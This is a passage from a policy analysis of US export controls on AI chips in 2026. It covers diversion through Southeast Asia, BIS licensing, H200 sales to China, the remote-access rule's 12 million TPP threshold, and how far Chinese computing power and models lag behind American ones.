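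The list also only partly matches the known cases. It includes Brazil, although the public accounts of the Super Micro, Gatekeeper, Keelung and Lui cases don't name Brazil as a route. It omits Taiwan, despite the Keelung charges, and India, although C4ADS found shipments to China through India and Bloomberg reported a much larger flow from there to Russia. BIS may have intelligence that explains these choices, and smugglers can hide shipments more easily in a country with a fast-growing data centre industry. Still, the evidence is good for Malaysia and Singapore and much thinner for Brazil.

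### Lost sales and delays

Critics of licensing usually begin with the harm to business. Hendrichs expects "delays of months" for new projects by companies with Chinese links. He thinks uncertainty is the bigger problem at first, because a lender won't finance a data centre if nobody knows when the chips will arrive. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, makes a similar point about investors. Shares in two Malaysian data centre builders fell nearly 20% the day after the announcement, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*. One analyst said an earlier American chip rule had delayed project awards by six or seven months.

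These costs fall mostly on Southeast Asian companies, and American chipmakers may not lose much. If Nvidia can sell every advanced chip it makes, a server that doesn't go to a Malaysian company will go to another buyer, quite possibly an American cloud company building nearby under the exemption. The objection would be stronger if chips stopped being scarce, because Nvidia would then lose the sale and a Chinese supplier might get it. Scarcity also makes chips easier to control, and it reduces what an American seller loses by waiting.

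### Routes that move

Smugglers can also move to a country that isn't on the list, and this may have happened already. After BIS extended its licence requirement to 43 countries in October 2023, much of the alleged diversion over the next two years ran through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which were not among the 43. That could be a coincidence, since these countries were building a lot of data centres anyway.

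Smugglers can afford to reroute chips through a new country. At the reported premium, each server in Lui's alleged order would have brought in about $140,000 extra, far more than a shell company costs. The Secretary can add countries without rewriting the whole rule, which helps BIS follow a route once it has moved, but some of the chips would already have gone by then.

However, large orders are harder to hide in some countries than in others. An order for 10,000 GPUs attracts little attention in Malaysia, where many companies have somewhere to put them. The same order from a country with no large data centres would stand out under the check that worked on Megaspeed, which compared the number of chips with the power supply. Small batches can go almost anywhere, so having to move should hurt the largest schemes most, and these account for most of the known volume.

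### One label for different countries

Countries labelled as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" differ widely in how much they have done to prevent it. Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore told CNA that Singapore and Malaysia have export-control laws, Thailand has not fully implemented its system, and Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade laws. Without such controls, she said, an importer may be able to re-export goods with no clear legal consequences.

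Singapore objects to its trade figures being treated as evidence of smuggling. It accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but only 1% of the chips in use, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Companies can place orders through a Singapore office for delivery elsewhere, which can explain the gap. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says the vast majority of these chips never enter the country. He is probably right, which makes the 22% poor evidence of smuggling, but Singapore companies could still be involved in diversion elsewhere. Megaspeed was a Singapore company, and most of its data centres were in other countries.

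The Emirates make the labelling look more political. BIS had long grouped the country with serious diversion risks, but upgraded it in July 2026. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the country's status as a "Major Defense Partner" and its support for American security interests. Those are reasons to reward an ally, but they have little bearing on whether chips are diverted. However, BIS also mentioned Emirati commitments to prevent diversion, and the approved list limits who can get chips without a licence.

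American officials can't enter a warehouse in Johor or question a director in Singapore without the local government's help. If resentment of the label makes a government less willing to help, the rule could weaken enforcement where BIS thinks it is most needed.

### How the listed countries responded

So far Singapore and Malaysia have cooperated. Singapore's government called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using it to get round other countries' laws, according to Ang (2026), *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Wong offered to help American officials check how companies use chips there, but repeated that Singapore does not enforce foreign export controls. On 17 November 2026 Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted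 access" for Singaporean users. These arrangements might eventually resemble the Emirati list.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply. Malaysia had already gone further in July 2025, when it began requiring a government permit to move high-performance American AI chips out of or through the country, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. The rule is more limited than the effective extension of American controls that The Decoder describes, because Malaysia decides for itself when to grant a permit. But it gives Malaysian customs officers a legal duty that American rules could not. The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2026 suggest that officers are now checking for these chips.

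China objected most strongly to the new US restrictions on AI chips, although it was not one of the five countries facing them. Its foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, and its commerce ministry hinted at retaliation, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*.

### Whether BIS can keep up

How well a licence requirement works depends on how well applications are reviewed. Case-by-case review takes the most work, and BIS already handled over 45,000 applications in 2024. Its standard estimate of an exporter's time per application is 29.7 minutes (Federal Register, 2026), which is about enough to fill in a form. Finding out who owns a Malaysian cloud company, who its customers are and whether its building has enough power takes much longer, and the government has to do most of that work.

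The exemption for American companies reduces the licensing workload considerably, since American cloud companies are among the largest buyers in the region. Ending the exception for small orders adds to that workload. Restoring it for orders of up to, say, 100 chips a year would free officials to study large orders, but smugglers could then split purchases among shell companies, a method CNAS has described. As a compromise, small buyers could skip the application, but sellers would still have to report each sale, as they already must for sales to American companies. BIS could then look for many small orders going to the same address.

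### Legal sales to China

The United States was approving large sales to China while it tightened the rules for Malaysia. Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, and on 15 January 2026 BIS changed its review policy to match.

The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS names, does about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 20,900. The TPP limit appears to have been set to include that chip. Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 are well above the limit.

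To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify several things:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers.
- Total shipments of that chip to China and Macau won't exceed 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
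- An independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment in the United States before export.

The exporter must also list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The revised review policy for chips going to China covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for re-exports, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States first, where a laboratory can test them and the government can charge for them. Trump's plan included a 25% fee, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that a higher tariff on chips at the same thresholds was introduced alongside it.

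Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the resulting licence data on 19 November 2026, the day the five-country rule took effect. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved about 26% of them, or 879,868 according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

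Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, reports approvals for Nvidia to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and for AMD to sell the same number each to the ride-hailing company Didi and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The repeated figure may mean that BIS was capping how many chips each seller could supply to each customer.

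Mathur found these approved orders marked "not shipped" in the records. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that about ten companies had clearance by May 2026 but had received nothing, and that in July Kessler told the committee shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

China also limited imports of H200s. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs had told agents not to let the chips in, and that officials had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Later that month, it reported that China had approved a first batch. A sale therefore needed consent from both the US government, which worried about helping China's AI industry, and the Chinese government, which worried about depending on American chips. This probably explains part of the gap between approvals and deliveries,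 but the public figures don't show how much.

### Policing diversion while selling to China

If every approved chip had arrived, legal sales would have added at least 880,000 H100-equivalents to China's supply, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into the country by the end of 2025. This raises the question of why BIS should pursue smugglers at all.

A sceptic would say that the two policies undo each other. H200 sales to Tencent in Shenzhen and to an ordinary company in Kuala Lumpur now both get case-by-case review, although Tencent's seller has more to certify. Malaysia may reasonably ask why its universities should wait for licences meant to keep chips from companies that Washington has agreed to supply. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list,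 and he questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review. Mast has also attacked the approvals. Both men want a harder line on China, so their complaint is a reason to grant fewer licences and doesn't support relaxing enforcement.

Kessler argues in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that selling the H200 to China "under controlled conditions" will strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Even if he is right, policing diversion still makes sense, because the conditions work only if buyers can't evade them. A smuggler can ignore a licence's limits on the type of chip, the number and the customer, and could supply a military university that BIS would refuse.

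The difference in chips matters more than it may seem. Epoch assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or similar models, each worth about 2.5 H100s. If the rest were H100s and H200s, the newer chips made up about 70% of the smuggled computing power:

(0.5 × 2.5) ÷ (0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.71

BIS still presumes denial for those chips, so under the January policy a Chinese company could not have legally obtained most of what smugglers were bringing in. Enforcement against that trade is consistent with selling H200s. Spending much enforcement effort on H200s bound for Alibaba is harder to justify while Alibaba can get a licence for them.

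Legal sales might help enforcement by lowering the price that smugglers can charge for older chips, but they could also open another route for diversion. The committee says Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling fronts to help supply its Chinese customers. Once a licensed H200 is in China, BIS depends on the buyer's promises and Beijing's cooperation to know who is using it.

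## Renting AI chips across borders

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's B300 chips can still use them if someone else installs them in Malaysia and rents them out. The company's engineers send their program and data over the internet, train a model on the chips, and download it as a file. This was apparently legal until November 2026, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published advice that supported it.

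### Why BIS treated renting as a service

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover exports of goods, software and technology. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that the EAR did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale).

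The October 2023 chip rules made this less certain. They required a licence for chips going to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but BIS did not spell out whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and companies built data centres there to sell computing power to China. Smugglers probably took some of those chips, but Chinese companies had less reason to buy from smugglers when they could rent chips instead.

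### How much computing power China rents

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* takes the figures from Nikkei Asia. The total includes the rented chips, so computing power rented abroad would rise from one unit for every three in China to one for every two. Chinese companies would have to rent 50% more in that year even if the stock inside China didn't grow.

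These are forecasts, and the second depends on whether large-scale renting stays legal. Rented capacity is also hard to count, because a rental contract leaves no customs record. Still, renting seems to be roughly as large as smuggling. Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, excluding rented chips, at the end of 2025.

Renting also makes it harder to tell who has broken the law. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let them buy. If he is right, the companies may have used smuggled chips or rented access to Blackwell chips in another country.

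### What section 744.24 requires

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added section 744.24, on renting, to the EAR. It also introduced the licences for Malaysia and four other countries. The Trump administration had resisted adding rules on renting before the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

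Under section 744.24, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, a total of more than 12 million TPP across all its chips to companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

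Suppose a data centre company in Japan orders 2,000 H100s, which otherwise need no licence there, and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The seller first has to find out who the data centre's customers are, and BIS expects it to obtain the results of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This is a large change for sellers, because investigators normally have to prove that a seller knew.

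The next step is to add up the customer's capacity. The Chinese customer's 1,000 H100s come to about 15.8 million TPP, so the seller needs a licence. The seller would still need one if it put 500 in Osaka and 500 in Tokyo, provided the sites are "linked data centers". These are sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole", even if their only link is digital.

It is less clear whose use BIS adds together. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that all the restricted companies receive, whereas Katten advises data centres to keep a running total for each customer group. If three unrelated Chinese customers each rented 300 H100s, the data centre would be over the threshold on WilmerHale's reading and well under it on Katten's.

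The seller also has to consider companies other than its direct customer. Katten explains that if a Singaporean firm rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the Chinese company's use counts, and so does a customer's supply of models to such a company. This part of the rule comes close to treating access to a model as an export.

A Chinese customer may start renting the chips a year after they are delivered. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, so the data centre's operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. The rule has no exception for American companies' data centres abroad. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a seller that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this rule.

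These checks will be hard to carry out. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that customers may share machines, work may move between connected sites, and an intermediary may hide the end user. A data centre that rents 3,000 chips to a reseller may have no direct way to identify the reseller's customers.

### Existing contracts and recommender systems

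Data centres that were already supplying restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. It is therefore unclear whether an operator that misses the deadline has broken the law or has only made it harder to buy more chips.

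Section 744.24 exempts computing that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products or content. A Chinese shopping site could rent 5,000 H100s in Japan to decide which shoes to show shoppers, provided the seller reports the arrangement to BIS. The site could not use the chips to write shoe descriptions, because the exemption excludes any system that generates new content.

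The same chips can do both jobs, so the exemption depends on someone knowing what the customer runs. The rule is also inconsistent about recommender systems. BIS states in the summary that the licence requirement will not apply to them, but Katten found a passage in the preamble that requires their operators to have a licence after the 90 days. Katten recommends confirming that the exemption is available before relying on it.

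Section 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States. National Law Review points out that a chip in Virginia has not been exported, so a Chinese company can rent chips there in quantities that would need a licence in Osaka. BIS justifies the rule by what the computing power could be used for, including weapons development and cyber-espionage. Those uses don't depend on where the chips are, although American investigators can at least enter a data centre in Virginia.

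### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is equal to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

That is about 95 servers of eight chips, which draw just under a megawatt before cooling. BIS's guidance of May 2025 had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Newer hardware reaches the limit sooner, as National Law Review calculates:

| Hardware | Number needed to exceed the threshold |
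| --- | --- |
| AMD MI325X | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 4 |

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and 40% of peak speed is a reasonable assumption. At 16 bits, 758 H100s would then do:

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second

A training run of 10^25 operations, the size at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would take:

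10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 386 days

A developer using only 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones, might finish in about 193 days. A run ten times larger would take more than ten years at 16 bits. A company that stays below the threshold could therefore train a fairly large model slowly, but could not keep up with a competitor with tens of thousands of chips.

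The limit matters much less for running a finished model. Generating one word fragment with a model of 70 billion weights takes about 140 billion operations. Even at a tenth of their peak speed, 758 H100s could produce roughly 500,000 fragments a second, enough for a sizeable commercial service.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a company uses at once, not how long it uses them. A company would need a licence to rent 2,000 H100s for a month but not to rent 700 for a year, even though the second rental provides more than four times as much computing.

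### Renting from several providers

A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of four unlinked providers. It would have 2,800 in total, nearly four times the threshold, but the number from each provider would be below it. This seems to be allowed, because Section 744.24 counts access at a single data centre or across linked ones, and neither BIS's summary nor the law firms' analyses describe any provision that adds unlinked providers together.

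The company would have trouble using all 2,800 chips to train one model, because chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly and connections between distant sites are slow. If it networked the sites to get round this, they might become "linked data centers", possibly without any of the providers knowing. But splitting the order should work well for running a finished model for customers or trying out many small experiments, because neither requires connecting the sites.

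BIS has two other ways to stop such an arrangement. It can send the provider an "is-informed" letter, although it would first have to discover the arrangement. It also says that the 2023 rule already requires a licence when a restricted company is a data centre's main remote user, with more than 50% of its computing power. On that reading, a licence would be required if a provider with 1,000 H100s rented 700 to one Chinese company, even though those 700 are below 12 million TPP, but not if the provider had 10,000 H100s.

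In November 2026, Nvidia told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Nvidia seems to have based this requirement on the older test. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could meet the requirement while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the new threshold.

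### Whether BIS has the authority

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a separate bill in 2025, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access. He told Congress that the existing "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It has not become law.

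WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. Ten months after the House vote, BIS issued a rule covering much of what the bill covered, without the new law. Together with the advice of 2009 and 2014, its support for the bill would give a company challenging the rule a good argument that BIS lacked the authority. That support isn't proof, because an agency can support a bill simply to remove doubt.

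BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and its case is strongest for new sales. When a seller ships H100s to Osaka, a physical item crosses a border, and BIS has long made licences depend on how the buyer will use an item. This is compatible with the 2009 advice, because BIS can regulate the shipment to the data centre without claiming that the Chinese customer receives an export.

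The case is weaker when the chips are already installed and only the customer changes. BIS then relies on treating a new use as a transfer within the country. This fits the EAR's definition, but it brings BIS very close to licensing the service itself.

BIS's hardest claim to defend is that arrangements in which a Chinese company was the main remote user have needed a licence since 2023. It says companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier data centres "significant but contestable". Many operators presumably relied on the older advice, and BIS did little to correct them. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that BIS's May 2026 guidance on chips for Chinese-owned companies abroad did not require data centres to stop using the chips they had.

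The courts may not settle any of this soon, because a data centre operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips has little to gain from suing the agency that decides whether it can get them.

### Nvidia's objection

Singh reports that Jensen Huang has repeatedly argued that the United States would benefit if Nvidia could sell more chips in China. His argument about sales also applies to renting. If Chinese developers can't rent Nvidia's chips, they have more reason to use Huawei's chips and write software for those instead, and Nvidia loses orders from the data centres that would have rented its chips to them.

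BIS replies that it wants the world to adopt American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes", but not where this threatens national security. There is also some evidence that renting doesn't keep Chinese developers using American technology. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, and this plan was already public when the rule came out. Nvidia's argument is stronger for the other large Chinese technology companies, which still depend heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. They have put off switching away from CUDA, and losing access could force them to do it.

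Renting also has an advantage over selling from Washington's point of view, because a provider can cut off a customer within hours, but nobody can recover a chip once it is in China. BIS's review policies partly reflect this. BIS presumes denial if a Chinese company asks to buy B300s, but it would consider case by case an application to supply the same chips to a Japanese data centre that rents them to that company.

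## What the chip controls have done to China's computing power

Chip controls could reduce the number of chips in China, the quality of Chinese models, or what the Chinese military and other users can do with AI, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. Researchers can estimate the number of chips from customs records, factory output and satellite images. They can test many of the models directly, because Chinese developers often publish the weights. Military use is much harder to observe, but it is the main reason BIS gives for the controls.

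### China's share of the chips

Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese figure includes Chinese-made chips but covers only chips located in China, so it excludes a data centre in Malaysia that rents to ByteDance. According to Institute for Progress figures reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*, rented chips make up 24% of Chinese companies' supply. Counting them would raise the Chinese share to about 13% (10 ÷ 0.76).

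ChinaTalk estimated China's total computing power in two ways. One writer added up shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much computing China's chatbots, business software, surveillance and training runs need, and got 2.8 million. The writers didn't share their numbers beforehand, but the close match depends on a guess. The second writer estimated that these uses need 558,000 H100-equivalents, then divided by 20%, the assumed share of China's chips in use at any moment. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would give 1.9 million.

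The largest data centres in China and the US also differ greatly in size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger had 19,000 in March 2026 and is projected to have 141,000 in early 2028. It uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.25 per chip in an ordinary H100 server, though China has plenty of electricity.

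The controls may not have caused all of this gap. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably have bought fewer chips anyway. But a lack of money doesn't seem to be limiting them now. Chinese companies have ordered about 6 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia chip they may legally buy, for about $70 billion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*. They expect to receive about 1% of them in the coming months. Buyers who expect so little have a reason to order more than they need, so the total exaggerates demand, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

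### Why Huawei can't make up the difference

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 it will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia:

| 2026 estimate | Huawei | Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

CFR's earlier *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimated about 4% for 2026, even though it assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips.

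The main limit on Huawei's chip production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 510,000 will depend on the stockpile or on smuggled memory, and 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has started producing HBM3, which South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of that output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

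If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If it also received smuggled HBM amounting to ten times what China could supply in 2028, on top of that supply, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

The processors themselves are also hard to make. The most advanced factories print circuits with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. The only maker of these machines is based in the Netherlands, which has kept them from China since 2019. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chips, uses older machines that have to print some layers in several passes. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process that TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips.

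Huawei could compensate with larger chips, but a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Suppose 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same rate of defects per square millimetre, the share of 800-square-millimetre AI chips that work would be:

0.7^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.12

This probably explains why Huawei shrank each piece of silicon in its main AI chip from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. At the defect rate in this example, the smaller size would nearly double the share of pieces that work, from 18% to 35%.

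Comparing chips by peak arithmetic may exaggerate Huawei's disadvantage in running finished models, because running them depends heavily on memory speed. The Ascend 950DT, due at the end of 2026, reads memory about as fast as an H100 but does only about half as much 8-bit arithmetic. Huawei's software puts it further behind than its chips' specifications suggest. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

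### The 2026 shortage

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported a severe chip shortage in China and linked it to Nvidia's stricter checks on Asian customers. According to Soha, a Chinese technology executive said domestic suppliers had sold everything, including low-end chips nobody had wanted before.

Prices support this account. In October an Nvidia B300 system sold for $2.8 million in China, nearly five times the price of about $600,000 elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. In July 2025 Chinese buyers were paying only about 50% extra for B200 servers.

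Nvidia's chips are scarce worldwide, and IFP reports that Jensen Huang has said of customer demand, "we are going to be short". This shortage raises prices outside China too, so it can't explain why the gap between Chinese and foreign prices grew so much.

Beijing's own restrictions are a better alternative explanation. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Chinese officials had not approved large imports. Together they have almost as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, according to the central estimate, so Beijing could relieve much of the shortage by letting them in. Companies that can't get H200s will also offer more for smuggled B300s. Demand has grown too. Tom's Hardware reports that China's total supply for 2026 is at most 3.5 million AI chips, while demand is well over 5 million.

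To separate these causes, we would need to know how many chips smugglers delivered. If deliveries fell while the price rose, enforcement or fear of it probably reduced the supply. If deliveries rose too, growing demand is the more likely cause. Nobody has published an estimate for 2026, but the price difference makes it likely that the stricter checks and the prosecutions that began to appear in late 2025 made banned chips harder to get.

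Tom's Hardware reports that the checks also led more Chinese companies to rent computing power. The November rule then restricted renting, and within weeks there were signs of disruption. Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, had not released GLM-5.5 as planned, and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, abandoned a $150 million deal to lease data centre capacity in Indonesia. *Jensen Huang is back*, in The Straits Times, reports that Tencent's president told analysts the company's next model could take longer to develop. Companies have some reason to blame American rules for delays that have other causes, but this is a less likely explanation for the cancelled lease.

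### How far behind the models are

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI gave many models the same tasks, and then estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task so that the results fitted this formula as closely as possible:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

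CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's model scored 800 on CAISI's scale, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so if DeepSeek's model had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

DeepSeek's own results put it only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate seems more reliable because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that developers couldn't have trained on. On one private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two models scored almost the same on mathematics competitions, whose questions are public.

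Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old. At hacking tasks, it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. On Arena, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes the reaction to the ranking.

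The British and American government testers found a much larger gap at hacking. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the models tried to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 could therefore lead at one kind of programming and be far behind at another, so a single number of months doesn't describe its position relative to American models well.

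Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The results for DeepSeek and Z.ai are close to that average, so the delay doesn't seem to have grown much as the controls tightened. But if models are improving faster than before, a seven-month delay would mean a larger difference in ability.

### Why fewer chips haven't meant much weaker models

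The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, yet its lead in models is little more than half a year. One reason is that training has become more efficient. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, or about 58 days on 2,000 chips. ChinaTalk adds 50% to that figure because Chinese developers have an incentive to understate how many chips they use. The reported figure also excludes failed experiments. Even so, a developer could train such a model with far fewer chips than the largest American companies own. American developers can also use efficient methods, and they have more chips, so efficiency helps China reach a given level of ability more than it helps China take the lead.

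Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, reduces the computing a developer needs to catch up. The American government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If he is right, the ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 comes partly from computing that Anthropic did on American chips.

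Chinese developers have also had many more chips than the controls were meant to allow. The Institute for Progress attributes 22% of China's AI computing power to smuggling, in addition to the 24% that is rented. Without these two sources, China would have had only 54% as much computing power. Chinese models are therefore poor evidence of what developers there could do under controls that worked.

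A chip shortage may also reduce the number of users a company can serve before it weakens the company's best model. ChinaTalk estimates that China needs only about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training, less than 5% of the total it estimates the country has. That figure is rough, and training needs the best chips. But a company could protect its most important training run by giving customers slower service or running fewer experiments, and neither change would show up in benchmarks of the finished model.

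### Military and other users

The evidence on chips and models doesn't show what the Chinese military can do with them. Procurement records show that military units and universities want Nvidia's chips, and sometimes that they bought them, but ChinaTalk notes that military use of AI leaves almost no public trace. ChinaTalk guesses that surveillance, industrial and military-related systems together need the equivalent of 45,000 H100s running continuously, and says this is the figure it trusts least.

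Controls that limit China's total supply of chips could easily fail to stop a small military project. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each. An army can afford one even at the recent price in China of more than $900,000, and it can download a Chinese model for free. The government could also give the army priority during a shortage.

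Uses that need constant computing are more vulnerable. Identifying people across hundreds of millions of surveillance cameras, continuously analysing satellite images and training specialised models could each require large data centres. Ordinary businesses may notice little. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education technology company, said the latest restrictions had hardly affected companies that build applications on existing models, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

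### Whether the controls help Huawei

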